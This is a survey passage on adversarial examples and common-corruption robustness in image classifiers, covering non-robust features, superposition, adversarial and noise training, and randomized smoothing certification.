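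Kindermans and Staats tested whether ordinary and adversarial errors occur on the same kinds of pictures. They used computer-drawn curves instead of photographs, because nobody knows exactly where the true boundary between two classes of photographs lies. Their program draws a curve in a picture of 60 by 60 pixels, and the task is to say whether the curve crosses itself. The program computes the correct label from the numbers that generate the curve. The researchers could gradually change those numbers until the correct label changed, and so estimate how close each picture is to the true boundary and therefore how difficult it is.

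They trained a network on 66 million pictures, about 55 times as many as in ImageNet, and it labelled 98.75% of test pictures correctly. Its mistakes were mostly on hard cases, with 53% falling within the smallest measured distance from the true boundary, compared with 6% of all pictures. But searching for pixel changes within an ℓ2 budget of 0.15, which are very hard to see, reduced accuracy to 12.86%. These adversarial errors were no closer to the true boundary than ordinary pictures were, and they included curves that are easy for people to classify.

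When Kindermans and Staats let the search change only the numbers that generate the curve, it could produce only pictures that the program could draw. Accuracy then fell no lower than 94.8%. They conclude that nearly all the pixel-level errors occur on pictures the program can't draw, where the network had no training examples.

This result counts against explaining adversarial errors by ordinary test errors, because the two occur on different pictures. It counts less against the argument from noise, since noisy pictures also lie outside the program's range. A further experiment fits the noise argument well. Kindermans and Staats trained a network on pictures with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.08, and it was 92.84% accurate under the same pixel search. The remaining adversarial errors were mostly on difficult curves. By the flat-boundary formula, keeping errors at least 0.15 away requires an error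 rate of at most 3% in that noise, which should not be hard to achieve.

They do not expect training with noise to work as well on photographs, which are fewer and often have ambiguous labels. Resolution also affects accuracy. With pictures of 120 by 120 pixels and the same amount of change per pixel, the noise-trained network's accuracy fell to 88.52%.

### Predictive patterns that people do not see

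*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues instead that networks fail because their training data contain patterns that really do predict the class but that a tiny perturbation can reverse.

With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, they define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number. The feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, and robustly useful if the average stays positive when an adversary chooses the worst allowed perturbation for each picture. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. In the artificial pictures of lines by Fawzi and colleagues, the direction of the line is a robust feature, while the slight difference in overall brightness is a non-robust one, though it predicts the class perfectly. Ordinary training rewards a network for using either kind.

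To test this on real data, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels all look wrong:

1. Take a CIFAR-10 training picture, such as a dog, and choose another class at random, such as "cat".
2. Search for a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.5 that makes an ordinary network answer "cat".
3. Store the perturbed picture, which still looks like a dog, with the label "cat".
4. Do this for every picture, train a new network on the result, and test it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

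The new network got 63.3% of the test pictures right, where guessing would get 10%. In a stricter version, every class had a fixed replacement label, so all dogs were labelled "horse", for example. A network that learned from the visible animals would give wrong answers on the test set, but the trained network still got 43.7% right. The perturbations must therefore contain information about real cats and horses that carries over to new pictures. If they only exploited random flaws in the first network, a second network could not have learned the task from them.

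In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed fragile patterns from the data by rebuilding each training picture to keep the features used by an adversarially trained network. They then trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way. It classified 21.85% of test pictures correctly under attack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, while a network trained on the original pictures scored 0%. Both networks were trained the same way, so the data must account for the difference. But the adversarially trained network scored 70.90%, which means that much of its robustness did not carry over.

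Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, calculated that faint robust features in the perturbations could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% test accuracy that Ilyas and colleagues reached in the relabelling experiment on a simplified version of ImageNet. The accuracy in the stricter version of the experiment is harder to explain this way, because the visible features there point to the wrong class.

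### Errors peculiar to one network

Not all adversarial perturbations use such features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that reflect flaws in one classifier rather than any property of the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and note that a new network can't learn the task from these examples.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tried to tell the two kinds apart by checking whether a perturbation also affects four other networks that differ from the attacked one only in their random starting weights. When they applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to the perturbed pictures, ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time. Examples built to avoid affecting the other networks kept it 3.9% of the time, and the attacked network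 usually went back to the correct answer.

With small budgets, many perturbations that fooled one network hardly affected the others, while larger perturbations mostly did affect them. This matters for the noise argument because the flat-boundary formula concerns the nearest error, which may often be specific to one network. But the test could overcount such errors, because a very small perturbation that just crosses one network's boundary may not reach another's, even if both networks use the same fragile feature.

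### Interference between features

A newer explanation concerns how networks store features. Many researchers think that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its internal values. A layer with m values has room for only m directions at right angles to each other. If the network stores more features than that, some directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition. Activating one feature then also slightly activates others. If aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ is its direction, with length 1, the network's reading of feature j is

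aⱼ + the sum of aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ) over all other features i

In an ordinary picture, few features are active, so the sum stays small. An attacker can activate many features slightly, each with the sign that does the most damage. If 100 features each overlap with feature j by 0.1 and the attacker changes each by 0.1, the reading changes by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. These small feature changes add up in the same way as thousands of small pixel changes in a linear classifier.

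In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) built small linear networks in which they could calculate the interference exactly. Each input number was evidence for one class, and the correct answer was the class with the most evidence. The networks had fewer internal values than classes, for example 10 values for 30 classes. The perturbations found by projected gradient descent closely matched the directions predicted from the interference, with cosines between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 is a perfect match). When the network had one internal value per class, 1,000 attempts found no adversarial examples at any perturbation size limit tested.

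The same experiments suggest why perturbations transfer from one network to another. When the input numbers were independent, networks with different starting weights arranged their features differently, and only 5% of perturbations transferred. When strong correlations in the data led every network to arrange its features in nearly the same way, 98% transferred.

The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer into vision transformers and measured how well the overlaps between classes predicted a perturbation's effects on classes other than the original and the wrong answer. When the layer had two values to represent CIFAR-10's ten classes, the correlation was 0.89, but the network classified only 58.7% of unaltered pictures correctly. With ten values, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. They conclude that superposition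 is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suspect that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. In their small networks, more superposition generally made attacks more damaging, and adversarial training reduced superposition. Their evidence for ResNet-18 was indirect. They counted active features using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks internal values down into features. In the last stage, projected gradient descent raised the count from 126 to 351, but one gradient sign step raised it only to 128. The large increase may therefore reflect long searches more than adversarial examples in general.

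### Which explanations can be true together

The noise account is compatible with both non-robust features and superposition. Its formula relates two measurements of the same boundary, while non-robust features and interference are proposed reasons why the boundary is so close. Ilyas and colleagues note that the noise account doesn't explain where the errors in noise come from. They also expect noise to disrupt non-robust features more than robust ones, which would make non-robust features a cause of both kinds of failure.

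A good fit to the formula can't show whether the cause is a fragile feature or interference. Ilyas and colleagues analyse their theory with a linear classifier, and Stevinson and colleagues test theirs on linear networks. In both models the boundary between any two classes is flat, so the formula holds exactly.

The noise account would be doubtful if networks with equal error rates in noise often had very different distances to the nearest adversarial error. The MNIST network and the jointly trained network of Rusak and colleagues show this mismatch, but both were trained for one kind of robustness. The evidence for a close link between error rate in noise and adversarial distance is much stronger among ordinarily trained networks.

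Separating non-robust features from superposition is harder, because both can explain why perturbations transfer. Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition also explains the relabelling experiment, because a perturbation would activate overlapping combinations of features that are useful for real pictures. The most informative test would keep the training data fixed and give the network room to store every feature separately. Adversarial errors should then become rare if interference causes them, but remain if the cause is fragile patterns in the data, which would still predict the class.

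The small networks of Stevinson and colleagues come close to this test, but their data contained no fragile patterns of the kind Ilyas and colleagues describe. All the inputs counted equally towards the correct answer, so a perturbation could not exploit a pattern that the true label ignored. Their vision transformer is more informative. It had ten internal values for ten classes, and attacks on it still succeeded, but overlap between the classes explained little of the attacks' structure. That suggests another cause, unless the interference occurs in earlier layers. Gorton and Lewis note that nobody can yet control superposition in a real network, so the decisive version of this experiment is not yet possible.

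## Whether training against one kind of perturbation protects against the other

If random noise and adversarial perturbations make networks fail for the same reason, training against one should also help against the other, and to some extent it does. Networks trained on random noise resist adversarial perturbations somewhat better than ordinary networks, and training on adversarial perturbations often improves accuracy on noisy images. But adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and it can make a network much less accurate on images with fog or low contrast.

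### Training on the worst case or on the average

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss over the training pictures. Adversarial training replaces each picture's loss with the highest loss that any perturbation within the budget can cause:

minimise over θ: E over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y) ]

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the training procedure approximates it with a search:

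1. Take a batch of training pictures.
2. Run projected gradient descent on each picture against the current weights.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed pictures.
4. Repeat with the next batch, computing new perturbations, because the new weights have different weaknesses.

With a seven-step search for the perturbation, each weight update takes about eight gradient computations instead of one. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, used a single search step for small perturbation budgets, which only doubles the computation of ordinary training. At larger budgets, a network trained this way may resist one-step perturbations but still fail against those found by a longer search.

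Noise augmentation replaces the maximum with an average over random noise:

minimise over θ: E over (x, y) of E over δ ~ N(0, σ²I) of L(x + δ, y)

Here N(0, σ²I) stands for Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. No search is necessary, so training costs about the same as usual.

Adversarial robustness and noise robustness are closely related for a linear classifier. In the aeroplane example, the weight vector has an ℓ2 norm of 5.54, so the worst perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 0.1 lowers the score by 0.1 × 5.54, or about 0.55. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 has an ℓ2 norm of about 5.5 and shifts the score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.55. The much smaller worst-case perturbation therefore has about the same effect as the noise, and both kinds of training favor a boundary farther from the pictures.

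This helps explain how training against tiny adversarial perturbations can protect against much larger random ones. Kireev and colleagues trained with an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 and point out that common corruptions are about ten times that size. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues argue that greater ℓ2 adversarial robustness provably increases robustness to random noise. For noise much larger than the budget, however, such an argument holds only if the decision boundary is nearly flat, and it does not extend to corruptions such as fog.

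A neural network's low average loss at one noise level doesn't guarantee low loss at others. Kireev and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with σ = 0.05 noise on every picture, then measured its loss at different noise levels. The loss was lowest just below σ = 0.05 and higher for both weaker and stronger noise. Adding noise to only half of each batch largely fixed this problem, and the adversarially trained network did not have it.

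### Cross-tests on CIFAR-10

Ford and colleagues compared three networks on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C. One was trained normally, one was the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, and one was trained on Gaussian noise with σ between 0 and 0.1. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five severity levels except in the last two rows. The overall average excludes Gaussian noise because one network was trained on it.

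| Corruption | Ordinary | Adversarial | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 76.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Shot noise | 59.3 | 82.8 | 91.8 |
| Glass blur | 51.1 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| Motion blur | 81.2 | 80.5 | 71.6 |
| Brightness | 94.0 | 87.1 | 91.8 |
| Fog | 90.4 | 72.7 | 71.5 |
| Contrast | 92.2 | 77.0 | 58.9 |
| Fog, highest severity | 76.6 | 44.2 | 38.0 |
| Contrast, highest severity | 85.7 | 55.3 | 19.4 |

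Adversarial training protects this network well against noise. The trained network labels 82.8% of pictures with shot noise correctly, not far below its 87.3% on unaltered pictures. But its accuracy drops by about 30 percentage points at the highest severity of both fog and contrast, and training on noise lowers accuracy there even more.

Whether adversarial training helps overall depends on how the results for different corruptions are combined. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, repeated the comparison and found that adversarial training raised average accuracy from 77% to 81% but worsened the mean corruption error from 100 to 108. That measure divides the error rate on each corruption by the ordinary network's, so it gives great weight to corruptions that the ordinary network handles well. Under changes in brightness,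 the error rate rose from 5.1% to 13.0%, a score of 255. Under glass blur, it fell from 43.2% to 19.8%, a score of 46. These two scores average about 150, which is worse than the ordinary network's 100, although the network gained far more accuracy under glass blur than it lost under changes in brightness.

Ford and colleagues found that noise training moderately improved adversarial robustness, though less than adversarial training did. Noise training does not fully protect even against noise. A network trained with σ = 0.15 correctly labelled 99.9% of its noisy training pictures but only 77.5% of new pictures with the same noise.

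Ford and colleagues also tested published defences that other researchers had already broken. These defences had made gradients uninformative, so searches for adversarial examples failed even though misclassified inputs remained nearby. None of the defences improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. A claimed adversarial defence that does not improve accuracy in noise therefore deserves suspicion, although the MNIST network described earlier is an exception.

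### Cross-tests on ImageNet

Rusak and colleagues tested both directions on ImageNet with ResNet-50 networks and found a less favourable result for adversarial training. In the table, "learned noise" means joint training with their noise generator, and all figures are percentages of pictures labelled correctly.

| Training | Unaltered | ℓ2 attack, 0.12 | ℓ∞ attack, 0.001 | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C without noise types |
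|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.2 | 41.1 | 18.1 | 39.2 | 42.3 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.3 | 49.0 | 28.1 | 49.4 | 47.1 |
| Learned noise | 75.7 | 50.1 | 28.6 | 51.1 | 47.7 |
| Adversarial | 60.5 | 58.1 | 58.5 | 29.1 | 32.0 |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C by about ten points. The largest drops were again in fog, from 45.8% to 5.8%, and at low contrast, from 39.1% to 7.8%. Accuracy improved on glass blur, pixelation and JPEG compression. A larger network, ResNet-152, also lost ten points overall.

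Much of this loss probably comes from lower accuracy in general. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 is 14.7 points less accurate than the ordinary one on unaltered pictures, which is a larger gap than on ImageNet-C. Gaussian noise lowers its accuracy by 40 points, to 20.5%, and lowers the ordinary network's by 46 points, to 29.3%. The adversarially trained network is therefore less accurate in noise because it starts from a much lower level, even though its accuracy drops slightly less.

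Training on noise worked better for corruptions. Gaussian noise raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by ten points, and by nearly five points on corruption types other than noise. Learned noise added another 1.7 points overall.

Noise training raises adversarial accuracy by eight to eleven points, but these tests use very small budgets. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.001 is about a sixteenth of the 4/255 that researchers usually allow on ImageNet. On MNIST, where Rusak and colleagues used larger budgets, noise training raised accuracy from 73.2% to 89.2% under an ℓ2 attack of 1.5, and from 55.8% to 73.6% under an ℓ∞ attack of 0.1.

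The linear aeroplane classifier suggests why noise training is unlikely to protect much at the usual ℓ∞ budgets. Changing every value by 8/255 in the worst direction lowers the score by 9.6. Gaussian noise would need a σ of about 1.74 to shift the score by that much in a typical sample. That is more than the full range from black to white, and a picture with that much noise would be useless for training.

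### Why the results conflict

The size of the training budget explains much of the disagreement about adversarial training. Kireev and colleagues observe that earlier tests had used publicly available networks, which other researchers had trained for adversarial robustness at large budgets. They instead trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different ℓ∞ budgets and compared them on CIFAR-10-C:

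| Training budget | Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C (%) |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 74.5 |
| 1/255 | 82.7 |
| 8/255 | 73.8 |

The smaller budget improved accuracy by about eight points, while the usual budget slightly reduced it. Kireev and colleagues attribute this to the fact that larger budgets lower accuracy on unaltered pictures, which eventually outweighs the gain in stability. With a budget of 1/255, the network still labelled 93.3% of such pictures correctly, compared with 95.1% after ordinary training.

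*Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) tested two sizes of network and found the same pattern. Accuracy on almost every corruption fell once the budget exceeded 1/255 or 2/255. A budget of 2/255 gave the best average for both networks, but the second-best budget was 1/255 for the smaller network and 4/255 for the larger one. Larger networks may therefore tolerate larger budgets, which could partly explain why Ford and colleagues found a gain at 8/255 with a wide network while Kireev and colleagues found a small loss with ResNet-18.

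The training method may also matter. In *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020), a network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy on unperturbed inputs against stability, did worse on common corruptions than a normally trained network.

A smaller budget only partly reconciles the results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. When Kireev and colleagues tested a 100-class subset of ImageNet, adversarial training with the best budget they found raised accuracy on corrupted pictures from 47.5% to 47.7% for the ℓ∞ norm and to 48.4% for the ℓ2 norm. Tuning the budget can apparently avoid the large loss that Rusak and colleagues measured, but the benefit on ImageNet photographs is small.

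The share of training pictures that receive noise also matters. When Kireev and colleagues added noise to every CIFAR-10 picture, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 80.5%. When they added it to only half of each batch, as Rusak and colleagues do, accuracy rose to 85.0%. On the ImageNet subset, the same change raised accuracy from 46.7% to 55.2%. Both methods have an advantage because the benchmark includes Gaussian noise.

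File compression is another source of disagreement. The published ImageNet-C images are JPEG files, and compression subtly changes the noise in them. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on Gaussian noise and tested it on the same type of noise at the highest severity. The network labelled 57% of images correctly when they added the noise directly, but only 10% when they used the published files. A person can hardly see the difference, so the network had evidently adapted to a very particular kind of noise.

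### The frequency explanation

Yin and colleagues offer an explanation for the uneven pattern across corruptions. A Fourier transform expresses a picture as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves change gradually across the picture, like the shading of a sky, and high-frequency waves change from one pixel to the next. Most of a photograph's strength lies in the low frequencies. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so it has far more high-frequency content than photographs do. Fog and contrast changes mainly affect the low frequencies.

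According to this account, adversarial training and noise training both teach a network to rely less on high frequencies and more on low ones. The network then does better when a corruption disturbs fine detail and worse when it disturbs the broad pattern of light and dark.

To test this, Yin and colleagues added waves of a single frequency, all with the same L2 norm, to CIFAR-10 images. The normally trained network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and noise training made networks far more stable at high frequencies but slightly less stable at the lowest. In another test, which used random noise filtered to contain only the lowest frequencies, the normally trained network made fewer than half as many errors as either of the others.

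They also trained a network behind a filter that removed high frequencies from every picture. This method involves no adversary and no added noise, yet its results resembled those of the other two methods. Accuracy rose from 56.8% to 87.7% under glass blur and from 67.7% to 74.5% under shot noise, but fell from 90.0% to 81.9% in fog and from 82.3% to 69.2% under contrast changes.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) reports that adversarially trained ImageNet networks lose robustness to low-frequency corruptions such as contrast. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) compared 6,466 network designs, all adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. Designs with higher adversarial accuracy also tended to have higher accuracy under every severe corruption except contrast. Because every network was adversarially trained, the comparison can't show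 whether adversarial training itself improved accuracy under those corruptions.

However, frequency alone does not explain the loss of accuracy in fog. Yin and colleagues created "fog noise", which is random but has the same average strength at each frequency as the fog corruption. Training on it made a network more stable against low-frequency waves, but the network's accuracy on the heaviest fog corruption fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because photographs carry so much of their information in the low ones.

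Reduced contrast may also lower accuracy more directly. Unlike added noise, fog and low contrast shrink the differences between pixels. If contrast falls to a tenth, a difference of 0.2 between two pixels shrinks to 0.02, which is smaller than the changes of 8/255 that adversarial training trains a network to ignore. This would fit another result from Ford and colleagues, in which accuracy under contrast changes was 58.9% after training on noise up to σ = 0.1 but only 41.5% with noise up to σ = 0.4.

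Yin and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations were spread across all frequencies for an ordinary network and concentrated in the low ones for the adversarially trained network. Filtering out high frequencies is therefore a poor defence, because an attacker can search for errors among the frequencies that remain. This helps explain why JPEG compression, which several researchers had proposed as a defence, failed.

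Noise training can avoid large losses in fog and at low contrast. The ImageNet network that Rusak and colleagues trained on Gaussian noise lost only about two points in fog and almost nothing under contrast changes. They started with a network that had already undergone ordinary training and left half of each batch unaltered.

More varied training can avoid the trade-off almost entirely. Yin and colleagues found that AutoAugment, a mixture of image transformations chosen to improve ordinary accuracy, raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C to 86%. It improved results on every corruption except pixelation, even though they had removed the transformations that alter brightness and contrast. Adversarial training can improve such methods further. Kireev and colleagues combined AugMix, another mixture of transformations, with a form of adversarial training that perturbs the network's internal values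 as well as the picture. This raised accuracy from 86.6% to 88.5% on CIFAR-10-C and from 52.3% to 54.8% on the ImageNet subset.

### Robust accuracy in 2026 and its cost

The usual source for current adversarial results is RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) introduced because researchers often overestimated the robustness of their own defences. It tests every network with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, only some of which use the gradient. It also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence, which can find more errors.

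In July 2026, Bunzel compared all 186 adversarially trained networks on the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The table gives the most robust network in each category and the best ordinary accuracy on the same dataset, in percent.

| Dataset and budget | Robust network, unaltered pictures | Robust network, under attack | Best ordinary network, unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6 | 75.28 | 99.5 |
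| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.51 | 87.28 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.13 | 44.78 | 96.08 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80 | 62.12 | 91.0 |

The best ImageNet network on the leaderboard gets more than a third of pictures wrong under an attack with the usual limit on perturbation size. It is also 12.2 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures than the best ordinary network. The newest network listed dates from 2024, so unlisted ones may do better.

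Comparing a robust network with the best ordinary network overstates how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because the two networks also differ in design and often in training data. Bunzel therefore compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust networks were less accurate by 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget, 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 budget, 17.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. About half of these comparisons used a similar design because nobody had published an ordinary result for the exact one, but on ImageNet all the designs matched.

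Robust accuracy on ImageNet has improved a lot without a further loss of ordinary accuracy. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) reported a record 38.61% under AutoAttack for the Swin-B transformer, with 74.36% on unaltered pictures. Both figures are well below those of the current leader, which uses the larger Swin-L. Longer training probably helped too. The Swin-B network had only ten passes of adversarial training through the data, compared with 300 for a Swin-L network that Reznik and colleagues tested, which has nearly the same robust accuracy as the leader.

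Adversarial training with very small perturbations can leave accuracy on unaltered pictures unchanged or even raise it. *RobustART* (2021) used adversarial perturbations of at most 0.5/255 in half of the training, which raised this accuracy for transformers but lowered it for convolutional networks. Results from convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 may therefore not predict how adversarial training affects newer designs.

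Even the best robust networks do not classify pictures as people do. Reznik and colleagues generated pictures on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. They then tested 17 other robust networks on the same pictures. The networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks trained against small perturbations evidently still make errors on pictures that people find fairly clear.

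Ordinary networks can become much more robust to common corruptions without adversarial training, as earlier results on ImageNet-C showed. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports average failure rates on ImageNet-C of 39.3% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 21.3% for a large vision transformer trained on a bigger set of labelled photographs. But more data alone is not enough, because a smaller transformer trained on 400 million captioned web pictures failed 38.4% of the time.

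Training on specific corruptions still gives narrow protection in vision transformers. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) uses "adversarial" to mean further training on blurred or noisy pictures, without searching for the worst perturbation. Training a vision transformer on either blur or noise hardly changed its accuracy on the other, or on unaltered pictures. Rusak and colleagues obtained broader gains from training ResNet-50 on noise, so the benefit of noise training may depend on the network as well as the strength of the noise.

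## Random noise as a defence against adversarial perturbations

Training a network on noisy pictures protects it only partly against adversarial perturbations. Noise can protect it more if it is also added when the network classifies a picture. Randomized smoothing takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of each picture, and a theorem guarantees that no perturbation below a certain ℓ2 length can change the result. Simpler defences that add noise without such a guarantee often do well in tests, but they can lose much of their protection when an attack accounts for the noise.

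### The vote and the certified radius

Randomized smoothing starts with an ordinary network f, called the base classifier, and builds a new classifier g from it. The new classifier's answer is the class that f is most likely to give to the picture x plus Gaussian noise:

g(x) = the class c with the highest P over η ~ N(0, σ²I) of (f(x + η) = c)

Here η is the noise. Let p_A be the probability of the most likely class, A, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g still answers A for every perturbed picture x + δ if the ℓ2 norm of δ is below the certified radius

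R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Suppose σ = 0.5 and the base classifier labels 99% of the noisy copies "aeroplane" and 1% "cat". Then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. If the vote were 90% to 10%, R would be 0.64, and at 60% to 40%, only 0.13. The noise is much longer than the perturbations it protects against. On CIFAR-10, this noise has a length of about 28, or 24 times the radius of 1.16.

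The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier. Other researchers had already proved smaller radii for the same method. Cohen and colleagues showed that their radius is the largest that can be guaranteed from σ, p_A and p_B alone.

### Counting the votes

Nobody can compute p_A and p_B exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of the picture and note the most common label.
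2. Run it on 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for that label.
3. Compute a lower bound on the label's true vote share. The bound may be too high with a probability of at most 0.1%.
4. If the bound is above one half, use it as p_A, use 1 − p_A as p_B, and output the label with its radius. Otherwise, give no answer.

Step 2 needs new copies because the winner of the first vote may have won partly by chance, in which case reusing the first copies would overestimate its share. With p_B = 1 − p_A, the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

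For the same observed vote share, more copies give a larger certified radius. If 99 out of 100 copies agree, the lower bound on the vote share is only about 91%, and the radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.67 instead of 1.16. If 99,000 out of 100,000 agree, the radius is only about 0.02 below 1.16. Even a unanimous vote gives a limited radius, because a few dissenting votes might be missing from the sample by chance. With 100,000 copies, the limit is about 3.8σ, and certifying a radius of 5σ would take about 24 million copies.

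### Why a flat boundary is the worst case

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. Suppose an attacker moves the picture from x to x + δ, so that the noisy copies centre on x + δ. We want to know whether class A still gets more than half of the votes. We know only one thing about the base classifier, which is A's vote share at x, so we have to find the classifier with that share for which A loses the most votes.

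This worst classifier must give the label A to a set of points that has probability p_A under the noise around x and as little probability as possible under the noise around x + δ. It should therefore choose the points that are least likely under the moved noise compared with the original noise. For a point x + z, the probability density of the moved noise divided by that of the original noise is

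e^((δ·z)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²))

This ratio depends on z only through δ·z, which measures how far z lies in the direction of δ. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, and labels every point on the near side A and every point on the far side B.

By the earlier formula for a flat boundary, the near side has probability p_A when the boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. Moving the picture towards it by ‖δ‖ leaves class A with a vote share of

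Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

This share falls to one half when ‖δ‖ = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is the certified radius. In the aeroplane example, the vote share is at least 91% after a perturbation of length 0.5 and at least 63% after one of length 1.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) derives the result in another way that also covers more than two classes. For any base classifier, Φ⁻¹(vote share) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. A perturbation of length s can therefore lower Φ⁻¹(p_A) by at most s/σ and raise Φ⁻¹(p_B) by at most the same amount, so the two values can't meet until s reaches R.

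If the base classifier is linear, its boundary is flat, so smoothing changes none of its answers, and R equals the true distance to the boundary when we know the vote shares exactly. For other base classifiers, g may withstand perturbations longer than R.

### A guarantee for the vote, not for the network

With two classes, the certified radius equals the distance that the flat-boundary formula predicts from an error rate of 1 − p_A in noise. This distance is a guaranteed minimum for the voting classifier but only an estimate for the base classifier, and the estimate can be badly wrong if the boundary bends.

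Suppose a network labels every point near a CIFAR-10 picture correctly, except in a ball of radius 0.01 whose centre lies 0.02 from the picture. Noise with σ = 0.5 will practically never land in that ball, so the vote is almost unanimous and the voting classifier has a large certified radius. The network on its own still makes an error if the picture is perturbed by 0.01 towards the ball.

Real networks show the same gap. The network that Rusak and colleagues trained jointly with a noise generator tolerated very heavy Gaussian noise but often failed under tiny adversarial perturbations. Good noise robustness therefore does not certify that a network will resist adversarial perturbations when it classifies each image in the usual single pass. The guarantee applies only if the deployed system takes the vote.

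The guarantee also doesn't mean the label is correct, since a wrong label can win the vote by a wide margin. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the percentage of test pictures that receive the correct label with a certified radius of at least r.

An attacker can also try to stop the classifier from answering. Cohen and colleagues note that a perturbation slightly shorter than R may bring the vote close to a tie, which often makes the sampling procedure abstain. Without an attack, a version that gives only a label and no radius abstained on 12% of ImageNet pictures when it used 100 noisy copies of each, and on 1% when it used 10,000.

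### What the guarantee costs

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture on one graphics processor. At that rate, certifying the 50,000 validation pictures would take more than 1,500 hours, as *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) points out. Producing a label without a radius is much faster, taking 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies of the picture.

Newer methods reduce this computation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times as fast. Park and colleagues train a second network to predict the vote shares from the original picture, so certification takes one evaluation instead of up to 10,000. The certified accuracy stays within 0.84 percentage points of that from ordinary sampling. However, their guarantee assumes that pictures received in use come from the same distribution as a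 set of calibration pictures, which may not be true of pictures an attacker supplies.

Sampling also leaves a small chance of a false certificate. *LipNeXt* (2026) argues that even a rate below 0.1% is too high for security-critical uses that require an absolute guarantee. It instead develops networks whose design limits how fast their outputs can change as the input changes, which gives a guarantee without sampling.

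The noise also lowers accuracy. A larger σ allows larger radii but hides more of the picture. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10 with one classifier and 10,000 noisy copies per picture. The table gives certified accuracy in percent.

| Noise level | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
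| σ = 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 28.6 | 11.2 | 0 |
| σ = 1.0 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 19.3 | 10.3 | 4.9 |

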